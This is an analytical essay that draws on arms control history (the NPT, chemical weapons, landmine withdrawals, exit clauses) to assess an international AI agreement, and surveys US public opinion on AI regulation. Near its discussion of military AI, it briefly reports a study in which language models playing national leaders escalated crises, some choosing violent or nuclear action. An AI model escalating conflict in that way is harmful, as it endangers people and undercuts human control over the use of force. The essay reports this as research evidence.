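Argentina and Brazil had no nuclear weapons, but both had built plants to enrich uranium outside international inspection, and each suspected the other. Their relations improved while generals still ruled both countries. The two governments settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. Elected governments then cooperated much more closely. Their presidents visited each other's enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988, and the two countries founded a joint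 inspection agency in 1991.

Both democracies nevertheless kept rejecting the NPT as discriminatory, Argentina for more than eleven years and Brazil for thirteen. Democratization therefore helped end their rivalry but was not enough to make either country join the treaty. Argentina moved first, under President Carlos Menem, who wanted Western investment and technology. Staying outside the treaty had also become harder. According to CSSS JMCNS's *NPT Briefing Book* (2019), the nuclear supplier states agreed in April 1992 to sell only to countries that opened all their nuclear activities to inspection.

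The same rule cannot explain Brazil's accession in 1998. Brazil had already accepted such inspections through an agreement with Argentina and the two inspection agencies, and it joined the suppliers' group in 1996. It had also committed itself in 1994 to the treaty that makes Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Brazil had therefore accepted almost all of the NPT's legal restrictions before it joined.

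India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out, although the Cold War had ended for them too and they faced the same supplier rule as the states that joined. Each still had a dangerous rival nearby and would have had to give up its nuclear weapons to join. Lower tension between the superpowers was evidently not enough for states that still faced danger in their own region.

### Syria and the threat of force

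Syria had long refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, citing Israel's nuclear weapons. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, near Damascus, and killed hundreds of people. The United States blamed the Syrian government and prepared air strikes, although Congress seemed unlikely to give the approval President Obama had requested. On 9 September, Secretary of State John Kerry remarked that Syria could avoid an attack by handing over its chemical weapons. Russia took up the idea that day, and Syria deposited its accession on 14 September.

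Fear clearly caused Syria's change of position. President Assad was still in power, the treaty's text was the same, and he had as much use for the weapons as before because the civil war was still going on. Russia's offer also mattered, because it let him give up the weapons without giving up power.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. Their removal eliminated most of a large arsenal during a war, but chemical attacks continued. Investigators from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspectorate, found that government forces had used chlorine in 2014 and 2015 and sarin in April 2017. OPCW investigators later attributed further attacks to government forces, including one at Douma in 2018. Inspectors also found repeated gaps in Syria's declaration, and in 2021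 the other parties suspended its voting rights. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities promised to cooperate. The OPCW then had more than 100 suspected sites to examine.

A state coerced into joining a treaty may still cheat. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ruler values his weapons at 10 and that refusing the treaty carries a 50% chance of strikes, which would mean a loss of 30. Refusing is worth 10 − 15 = −5 and giving up everything is worth 0, so he joins. But if he hides a fifth of the weapons, he keeps a value of 2. With a 40% chance of discovery and a 10% chance that strikes follow a discovery, his expected loss from hiding them is 0.4 × 0.1 × 30 = 1.2. This is less than 2, so he hides them. If strikes followed half of all discoveries, the expected loss would be 6 and he would give up everything.

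A threat that makes a state sign a treaty can also make it comply only if the threat lasts. The United States did not strike Syrian government forces over chemical weapons until April 2017, and that strike hit a single airbase.

### What each driver would require in AI

A lower external threat would help only if the United States and China believed that a conflict between them had become unlikely, or that a lead in AI would not decide it. AI diplomacy alone is very unlikely to change those beliefs, just as the NPT did not end the Cold War. A local dispute can also persist while relations improve elsewhere, as it did between India and Pakistan, and Taiwan could be such a dispute between the United States and China.

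A leader in AI might accept limits once its lead is secure, as France and China accepted a treaty that recognised their arsenals. But a nuclear weapon from 1967 would still have deterred an attack in 1992, whereas a leading AI model loses its lead within months. A limit would therefore have to preserve the leader's advantage in something that lasts longer, such as chips, or stop everyone's progress at about the same time. The other states would also have to accept staying behind, and the one in second place has a reason to wait until it has caught up.

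A cut-off date creates a further difficulty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which excludes India because it first did so in 1974. If governments announced in advance that an AI treaty would recognise only developers above a certain level, developers just below that level would have a reason to hurry to reach it.

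Restricting access to chips or markets could make it harder for a state to stay outside a treaty. The 1992 nuclear supplier rule worked because nearly all the important sellers applied it and buyers knew what they had to do. Chip restrictions would work the same way only if the outsider lacked a good substitute for several years and believed that joining would restore its access. China has reason to doubt that it would, because Congress added conditions to American reactor sales after the two governments had signed an agreement. Access to a large market gives steadier leverage over companies, because a company that wants customers there has to obey local law whatever its home government thinks. It gives less leverage over a military programme that sells nothing.

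A small state could conceivably be threatened with strikes on its data centres, much as the United States threatened Syria with strikes. Such a threat is harder to imagine against a nuclear power, because it can strike back.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposes a form of coercion that works between great powers. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if necessary, go as far as strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already in this position and want to make it more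 stable, for example by building data centres away from cities and giving rivals more insight into each other's projects.

Sabotage could make a treaty easier to reach if it convinced each government that a bid for dominance would fail, because governments would then lose little by giving up the attempt. For this to work, a state would have to detect a rival's bid in time, be able to stop it, and convince the rival that it would risk war to do so.

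Critics have questioned each of these conditions. Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers in 2025, argued that states cannot reliably observe how close a rival is to superintelligence. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted the parallel with nuclear deterrence, in which a nuclear-armed state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a government would have to attack first, based on an intelligence estimate. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that states have long deterred one another despite imperfect intelligence and imprecise red lines.

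Arnold's objection is serious even if the intelligence is good. Suppose that one large AI project in twenty is a bid for dominance, and that a spy agency flags 90% of these bids but also flags 10% of the other projects. Out of 1,000 projects, it would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless ones. About two-thirds of the sabotage would hit harmless projects, and each attack would give the victim a reason to retaliate.

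Sabotage might also only delay a determined state. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear work and made it secret. An AI developer could likewise split its training runs among many sites or hide them underground. Fear of strikes would also make inspection harder, because a rival could use a list of a country's data centres to choose targets. This is an acute case of Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off. A state can more easily grant the transparency that MAIM needs to a rival that is not threatening to bomb the sites it reveals.

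### How long late joiners took

| State and treaty | Opened for signature | Joined | Wait in years | Most likely driver of the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, NPT | 1968 | 1991 | 23 | lower threat and expected change of regime |
| China, NPT | 1968 | 1992 | 24 | cost of isolation |
| France, NPT | 1968 | 1992 | 24 | cost of isolation |
| Argentina, NPT | 1968 | 1995 | 27 | economic interest, after the threat had eased |
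| Brazil, NPT | 1968 | 1998 | 30 | little left to give up |
| Syria, Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | 2013 | 20 | coercion |

The final decisions could be quick. France was undecided on 8 May 1991 and announced its accession 26 days later, and Syria took five days after Kerry's remark. Most of the wait was for conditions to change, and no one could have planned a change like the end of the Cold War.

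A similar wait of 24 years would be too long for AI. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, dates only from 2017. If better methods every year halved the computing power needed for a given ability, a developer would need 1/32 as much after five years and about 1/17,000,000 as much after 24. A treaty that at first restricted only the few developers able to reach a dangerous ability would by then have to restrict almost anyone with a computer.

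Joining a treaty late also does not undo earlier harm. By American accounts, China probably gave Pakistan a bomb design and highly enriched uranium in the early 1980s, and Pakistan kept its nuclear programme after China joined the NPT. Similarly, a state that joined an AI treaty late could stop its companies from publishing dangerous models but could not recall those already published.

Negotiators may be able to get holdout states to join sooner by setting deadlines. The approaching 1995 conference seems to have given France a date by which to decide, and the conference forced a divided Chinese government to choose a position. The NPT's founders had scheduled the conference for 25 years after the treaty took effect, to decide whether to extend it. An AI treaty could require such a decision after two or three years, although a state that disliked the treaty might then wait for it to expire.

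## When a rising threat makes states refuse or leave

Finland also joined late. It kept landmines to defend its long border with Russia and stayed outside the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, until 2012. When the treaty took effect for Finland, the foreign minister, Erkki Tuomioja, promised full compliance, according to the convention's website, and by 2015 the country had destroyed its stockpile of a million mines. In July 2025 Finland gave notice that it was leaving, again because of the threat from Russia.

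### Five landmine withdrawals

On 18 March 2025, two weeks before Finland announced its intention to withdraw, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal. The Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025) cites a growing military threat to NATO members that border Russia and Belarus.

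| State | Joined | Vote in parliament, 2025 | Notice given | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 107 to 0 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 81 in favour | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 66 to 14 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 157 to 18 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | approved in June | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

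Opposition was weak everywhere. The Lithuanian broadcaster LRT (2025) reported that several critics of the plan were present but did not vote. In Latvia, all 14 opponents came from two parties, according to The Baltic Times' *Saeima supports Latvia's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025).

The treaty requires a departing state to explain its reasons. Lithuania gave the fullest military argument in its notice, the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025). It argued that mines would slow an invading army, strengthen other obstacles and wear down enemy troops psychologically. It added that Ukraine's membership of the treaty had not stopped Russia, which never joined, from mining Ukrainian land. Poland argued in its notice, the United Nations' *Poland* (2025), that an enemy could exploit the "military asymmetry" that Polish restraint created.

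In its withdrawal notice (United Nations, *Estonia*, 2025), Estonia called Russia an existential threat and withdrawal a "limited and proportionate response". Yet in March its defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, had told reporters that the Estonian military saw no need for the mines and had no plans to stockpile or use them. He wanted the region to decide in solidarity (Euronews, 2025). Estonia seems to have left at least partly to support its neighbours and send Russia a signal.

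### Whether fear of Russia explains them

The treaty's text had not changed, and all five governments named the same threat. Fear of Russia explains the votes much better than changes of government do. Each country had changed its prime minister since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, but the votes were too lopsided for that to explain them well.

It explains the timing less well, because the five governments waited three years. One possible reason they acted when they did is that the war had raised estimates of mines' usefulness as well as of the danger from Russia. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) recounts how Russian minefields in 2023 formed part of a defensive line more than 800 kilometres long, which did much to blunt Ukraine's counteroffensive. Another possible reason is that in early 2025 the new American administration cast doubt on how far it would defend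 Europe, although the notices don't mention this.

Delval and Rogers emphasise a legal reason for leaving before a war starts. Under Article 20, a withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but a state at war when the six months end has to stay until the war is over. Ukraine, which had joined the treaty in 2005, used anti-personnel mines after the invasion and received more from the United States in 2024. Because it was at war and could not lawfully leave, it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other parties replied in December that the treaty allows no suspension. The five states on NATO's eastern flank could avoid being held to the treaty during a war only by leaving while they were at peace. The *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb* acknowledged that Finland faced no immediate military threat.

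The drafters presumably wanted to hold states to the ban when they would be most tempted to break it, but the clause gave states that felt threatened a reason to leave early. An AI treaty that barred withdrawal during a crisis could have the same effect.

Norway also belongs to NATO and borders Russia, but it stayed in the treaty, and its government said it regretted Finland's decision to leave. Norway's border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and lies in the Arctic, whereas Finland's is 1,340 kilometres. Norway had also hosted the conference that adopted the treaty text in 1997. A government can evidently fear Russia without concluding that it needs mines, and a shorter border and a stronger attachment to the treaty both make that conclusion less likely. Canada, which leads NATO's forces in Latvia, also stayed. It regretted the withdrawals but blamed them on Russia.

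Critics doubt that the withdrawals will bring much security. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) describes the parliamentary procedures as rushed and stresses that mines cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. The director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines said that panic had driven Lithuania's decision, according to ICBL-CMC's *Nobel Peace Laureate Condemns Lithuania’s Second Withdrawal from A Humanitarian Disarmament Treaty*. If she is right, perceived threat still caused the withdrawal, but through poor judgment. But at least three of the five states wanted mines as well as a symbolic gesture, since Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that Finland, Lithuania and Poland planned to produce new ones.

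The ICBL called it Lithuania's second withdrawal because the country had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions, the 2008 treaty banning weapons that scatter many small bombs. Lithuania gave notice on 6 September 2024 and left on 6 March 2025. It explained in its notice (United Nations, *Lithuania*, 2024) that it had signed early in the hope that the rest of the region would follow, but Russia stayed out and used the weapons widely in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined the convention.

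Neither treaty ever protected its parties against Russia. The parties accepted a humanitarian rule when they expected no invasion, and they gave up little by doing so. The war raised G, which in the decision rule given earlier is what a party gives up by restraining itself. Cheating was not a factor, because Russia had promised nothing. A treaty that excludes the state its members fear most will last only while that fear stays low.

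### The end of two nuclear treaties

The INF Treaty did bind the main rival, Russia, but Russia cheated. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia later deployed. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Russia denied the violation and made its own accusations about American missile defence sites in Europe.

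The other reason was China, which had never joined the treaty and was free to build the missiles it denied to the United States and Russia. In 2017 the commander of American forces in the Pacific told Congress that about 95% of China's missile force would have violated the treaty if China had been a party. President Trump mentioned China when he announced the withdrawal. Russia also complained that its neighbours could build missiles it could not. In *No Losers*, the nuclear policy scholar George Perkovich suggests that a party may start to cheat when the military balance shifts against it, and that Russia may have seen the INF Treaty this way.

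Both threats were several years old by 2019. The Obama administration knew of the violation but stayed in the treaty while pressing Russia to comply. The threats therefore explain why an American government might want to leave, but the timing of the withdrawal was probably due to the change of government.

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without either country having withdrawn. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and ran for ten years from 2011, with one possible extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine. The treaty could not be extended again, and although President Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year, the two governments concluded no new agreement to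 keep them.

Before New START expired, Perkovich described the obstacles to such an agreement. American officials want forces that can deter Russia and China at the same time, which creates a security dilemma with both. He gives equal weight to American domestic politics, in which leaders lose more than they gain by compromising with an adversary. New START's end supports both explanations, and one case isn't enough to distinguish between them.

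### How exit clauses work

Arms control treaties usually let a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give notice and then wait before its withdrawal takes effect.

| Treaty | Notice period | Stated condition | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | extraordinary events | North Korea, 2003 (disputed) |
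| New START | 3 months | extraordinary events | none |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 6 months | extraordinary events | United States, 2002 |
| INF Treaty | 6 months | extraordinary events | United States, 2019 |
| Ottawa Convention | 6 months, longer if at war | full explanation of reasons | five states, 2025 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months, longer if at war | extraordinary events | none |
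| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years, with no exit before the end of 1936 | none | Japan, 1934 |

The condition has seldom stopped a state from leaving. President George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defences, because he wanted protection against third parties, namely terrorists and "rogue" states. Perkovich notes that Russia, the only other party to the treaty, was complying with it at the time. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 1993, reversed itself before the notice period ended and left in 2003. Many governments still don't recognise that exit as valid.

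Leaving is harder when a treaty has no provision on withdrawal. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can leave such a treaty only if all the others consent, the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies it. It can also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but only one that nobody foresaw and that radically transforms its obligations. Ukraine's foreign ministry made a similar argument when the country suspended its participation in the landmine ban. Delval and Rogers find the argument hard to sustain, because the ban exists to restrain states in armed conflict.

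Finke argues that a plausible way out matters even more in an AI agreement than in others, because governments are likely to change their views of the risks and benefits faster than in other fields. A state has less to fear from joining if it can leave when it turns out to be wrong, and one that can't leave may break the rules instead, as Ukraine did with landmines.

A short notice period can make a party more willing to join an agreement, but it can also make the agreement less durable because every other party can leave sooner. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agreement would avert an expected harm of 6 and would normally mean a loss of 3 for a party. The party also sees a 30% chance that an outsider will start to catch up with it, in which case it loses 2 for every month it has to wait before it may respond. With four months' notice, the expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × 8 =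 2.4, so the total is 5.4 and the party joins. With twelve months' notice, the expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × 24 = 7.2, so the total is 10.2 and the party refuses. But if the shorter notice makes the agreement less durable and lowers the harm averted from 6 to 5, the party refuses the four-month version as well.

### Four months' notice for an AI agreement

Finke settles on a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an assumed agreement between the NATO members and China that caps the size of training runs. The period is based on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and begins to build a data centre for them. A party that wants to stay ahead has to be free of the cap by the time the outsider is ready. Finke used the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took around four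 months, rather than the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale, which would take twelve.

A four-month notice period for withdrawal would be at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied in 2010, so most of those agreements require longer notice. It would be a month longer than New START's and two months shorter than the INF Treaty's.

The calculation works only if the party detects the construction at once. If it takes two months to detect it and then immediately gives notice of withdrawal, the cap still binds it for two months after the data centre opens. The outsider then needs time to train a model, which gives the party some extra time. Finke also assumes that construction will not get faster and that the parties cannot monitor or prevent an outsider's build-up. Good chip tracking would give earlier warning, allowing a longer notice period.

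The calculation covers only the departing state, and four months may be too short for the remaining parties. A cap on training runs does not ban building data centres, so a state could legally build the capacity for a much larger run, give notice, and start the run on the day its obligations ended. Other parties that feared this would probably give notice as soon as the first one did, and the agreement would end in four months. The landmine withdrawals were less dangerous in this respect, since Finland's exit did not put Norway at risk from Finnish mines.

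Finke would include the withdrawal clause only because some outsider might be able to develop frontier AI. If every capable state had joined, the agreement would instead run for five years with no such clause, and a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap during that time. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which barred any exit for more than a decade. It limited battleships while it lasted, but Japan gave notice in 1934, the limits ended two years later, and a naval race followed.

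### Autonomous weapons and military AI

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties decide by consensus. More than 120 states want a binding instrument. Russia insists that existing humanitarian law is enough, India has called a treaty premature, and the United States has long preferred voluntary principles. China says it supports a ban, but it defines the banned weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover few real ones. Among other conditions, a weapon would have to be impossible to stop once it is running.

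Russia was resisting a treaty on autonomous weapons years before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the war cannot have turned it against one. The war may have made other governments more tolerant of these weapons. Chesterman observes that many quietly accepted Ukraine's use of them out of sympathy with its cause. Accepting an ally's use of a weapon is a weaker position than opposing a ban, but it makes a later ban harder to defend.

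The United States supported the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, but in November 2025 it voted against a new one in the Assembly's disarmament committee. Russia and three other states also voted against it, while 156 voted in favour. The war and the rivalry with China were present in all three years. The obvious change was the new administration in Washington, although the wording of the resolutions also varied and may have contributed.

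Support has fallen in the voluntary talks as well. At the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. Rivalry did not stop the two from endorsing the same mild text, even though the United States had shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon less than two weeks earlier. In Seoul in 2024, a similar number of states endorsed a more detailed document, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed, and neither the United States nor China did.

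The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the difficulty there as a prisoner's dilemma, because governments do not want to fall behind their adversaries. The Netherlands still signed the declaration, as did Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine. Ukraine had the most reason of these countries to fear falling behind, but the declaration was voluntary and did not take any weapon away from it. Some delegates blamed the low number of signatures on tension between the United States and its European allies. Rivalry with China may also have influenced the American refusal, but there is no evidence of this comparable to the landmine notices, in which governments formally stated the threat they were responding to.

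Rivals have agreed on one narrow point. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system that started a nuclear war would endanger both countries, and neither gave up anything it wanted by agreeing. The statement was voluntary and included no way to verify compliance.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All of them tended to escalate, and most of them occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. The models are old and the crises were invented, so the results are weak evidence of how armed forces would use current systems. Fujimoto and Benz think arms control is not ready for this problem. Inspectors of nuclear missiles could rely on physical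 measurements that experts on both sides accepted, and nothing similar exists yet for the behaviour of an AI model. For now, they see more promise in confidence-building measures.

In November 2026, the next review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is due to meet in Geneva and receive the expert group's report on possible elements of an instrument. Under the consensus rule, either Russia or the United States could block a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The states that want a treaty could then negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine ban did after the same convention failed to ban mines in 1996. They had a treaty within about a year and a half, but Russia, China and the United States stayed out of it. If those three also stayed out of a ban on autonomous weapons, Poland and the Baltic states would, by joining, give up weapons that Russia was free to use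 against them. They have just left the landmine treaty to escape the same position.

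## How public fear reaches governments

In the countries that left the landmine treaty, fear of Russia led parliaments to approve withdrawal within months. Fear of AI has had less effect in the United States. In June 2026, 78% of likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards for the most advanced AI to no regulation, and 8% preferred no regulation, according to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute advocates caution on AI, so its questions may favour regulation, but the margin is very large. By early December, Congress had not passed any such standards.

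### From a shock to a law

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that governments act when officials see a problem, somebody has a workable proposal and the political mood favours it. He called such a moment a "policy window" and stressed that it soon closes. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", sudden and rare disasters that officials and the public learn about at the same time. Their work suggests that an alarming event leads to a binding rule only if people notice it, politicians roughly agree on its cause, somebody has a proposal ready, and a politician with enough power stands to gain by acting.

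The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 led to a law because four conditions were met. Pictures of oiled seabirds held the public's attention, and nobody disputed that a tanker had hit a reef. Congress had argued over oil-spill liability for more than a decade, so it had earlier bills to work from, and few members saw any advantage in defending tanker owners. President Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, after both houses passed the final text unanimously.

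After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, about 90% of Americans supported background checks for more gun sales. A Senate bill to require them still failed in April 2013, getting 54 of the 60 votes it needed. Many senators expected to lose more support from the minority that cared intensely about gun rights than they would gain from the majority.

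If each of the four steps independently had a 50% chance of success, one shock in sixteen would produce a binding rule. Having a proposal ready in advance might raise the chance of one step to 90%, but the overall chance would still be about one in nine.

Inquiries and voluntary codes are easier to arrange than laws. A president can appoint a commission without Congress, before anyone agrees on the cause, and public attention may fade by the time the commission reports. A voluntary code needs only the companies' consent, and companies have a reason to offer one while a law looks possible. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals. Softer measures are also easier to reverse. After the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, governments on several continents founded AI safety institutes, but within two years Britain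 and the United States had renamed theirs.

On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations cited that summer's AI incidents in a letter asking the Senate for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. The letter acknowledged the companies' new voluntary commitments but objected that the companies themselves decided what these covered. The campaigners therefore had a proposal ready, but agreement on what caused the incidents was harder to reach, because someone who blames careless engineering at one company will want a different law from someone who thinks that nobody can reliably control such systems.

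### Support for a rule when a rival has the technology

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. She reported in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* that 55% opposed them and 53% supported the campaign for a ban. Horowitz (2016) tested how firm this opposition was in an experiment described in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*. Among respondents who heard no argument for the weapons, 48% opposed them, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. He gave other respondents arguments for the weapons, such as that they would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Support rose significantly when he presented the weapons as more necessary. According to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he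 later said that people's moral qualms "go away" if they hear that adversaries are already developing the technology.

Carpenter replied in *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that Horowitz had used a convenience sample and given people only reasons to favour the weapons, with nothing about civilian deaths or malfunctions. Horowitz answered that he had wanted to test the limits of the opposition she had found, and that he expected unfavourable information to increase that opposition.

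A later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China supports that expectation. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about the risk of hitting the wrong targets affected opinion similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. This is consistent with Horowitz, because who the enemy is and whether it has the same weapons are separate questions.

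Recent surveys test only indirectly whether rivalry with China lowers support for AI regulation. A direct test would remind a random half of respondents of the race and compare their answers with those of the other half. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. More Republicans supported stricter rules than opposed them, though they were more divided than Democrats.

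America's New Majority Project, a Republican-leaning pollster, asked the same people about AI policy before and after they considered the possibility of China becoming the world leader. Afterwards, 33% wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as fast as possible, up 14% (presumably percentage points). The second answers may partly reflect what respondents thought the pollster wanted to hear, since it had just raised the threat. Still, reminding people of China seems to shift some towards faster development while leaving most in favour of regulation.

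In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical AI rules. The rules varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. Respondents chose rules that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than rules that put innovation first. They also preferred international rules, but by only about 3 points. This preference did not hold in the two countries whose consent matters most, since Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. The preference for safety was also weaker in China, where it fell just short of statistical significance.

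Respondents were not told whether other countries would obey an international rule, and Americans doubt that China would. In the New Majority poll, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. In a 2024 poll reported by TIME, half of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to impose safety restrictions on every country, while 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. But China would hardly accept restrictions imposed by Washington, so the half who wanted them were supporting an agreement that is unlikely to exist.

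Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, found that Americans rated US dominance in AI as very important but preferred multinational bodies and public-private partnerships to oversee it. Knowing more about AI may not resolve this tension. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulation, while RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people more familiar with AI also cared more about American leadership. Under the decision rule given earlier, people who know more about AI may see both more harm to avert and more to lose if a rival cheats. An actual Chinese breakthrough would be a much harder test of their support for restraint than a poll question is.

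### Catastrophe, electricity, jobs and children

Warnings of AI catastrophe raise concern about it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which a total of 10,800 participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it without reducing their concern about immediate harms, which still worried them much more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a larger change among 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard on AI and human extinction. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. However, they had chosen to attend, and the study had no control group.

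More concern may lead people to support a common rule without changing what they do on their own. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*, researchers told 482 of 993 respondents that unrestricted AI tools could erode quantitative skills in the long run. This shifted those respondents' beliefs by a substantial 0.43 standard deviations and raised their support for restrictions on everyone, but it had almost no effect on their own demand for the tools. They resemble the cautious party in a race, who will not hold back alone but may agree to if the others do. The comparison is limited, because the study concerned a risk to schoolwork and a restriction that a government could enforce on every family.

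Support for a rule also has to be strong enough to affect votes. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They argue that people avoid thinking about death and respond more to dangers they can relate to their own lives. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers come from organisations that work on public campaigns and policy, and they ran their test before the incidents of 2026. But their explanation would also fit the campaign against nuclear tests, in which parents learned that fallout was in their children's teeth.

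In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then discussing the break-in by AI agents at the software company Hugging Face, and mentioning catastrophe last. This order may persuade listeners, but it also makes it harder to tell which danger they want a law to address.

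| Concern | Evidence of public feeling | Rules that would address it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and data centres | 49% oppose new data centres in their area | Building limits, charges for power |
| Jobs | 41% of workers worry about losing their job or hours | Retraining, limits on automation |
| Children | One of the two most mobilising themes in the 2025 message test | Rules for chatbots |
| Loss of control | 84% agree that Congress should address the risk | Safety tests or limits for frontier AI |

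The figures on data centres and jobs come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026, and the last figure is from the AI Policy Institute. These figures do not show which concern is strongest, because agreeing that Congress should address a risk takes less conviction than opposing a building nearby. The first three kinds of rule can work without China's participation. A country that protects its children from chatbots benefits whatever other countries do, but one that limits its own frontier AI remains exposed to everyone else's.

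Opposition to data centres may partly reflect demand for AI safety. When the AI Policy Institute offered voters a choice between banning local data centres and allowing them without any AI rules, 57% chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was to allow data centres with rules for the AI systems they run. Those rules included protection for workers as well as safety requirements, so safety may account for only part of the drop.

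### The midterm elections of November 2026

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. They will hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

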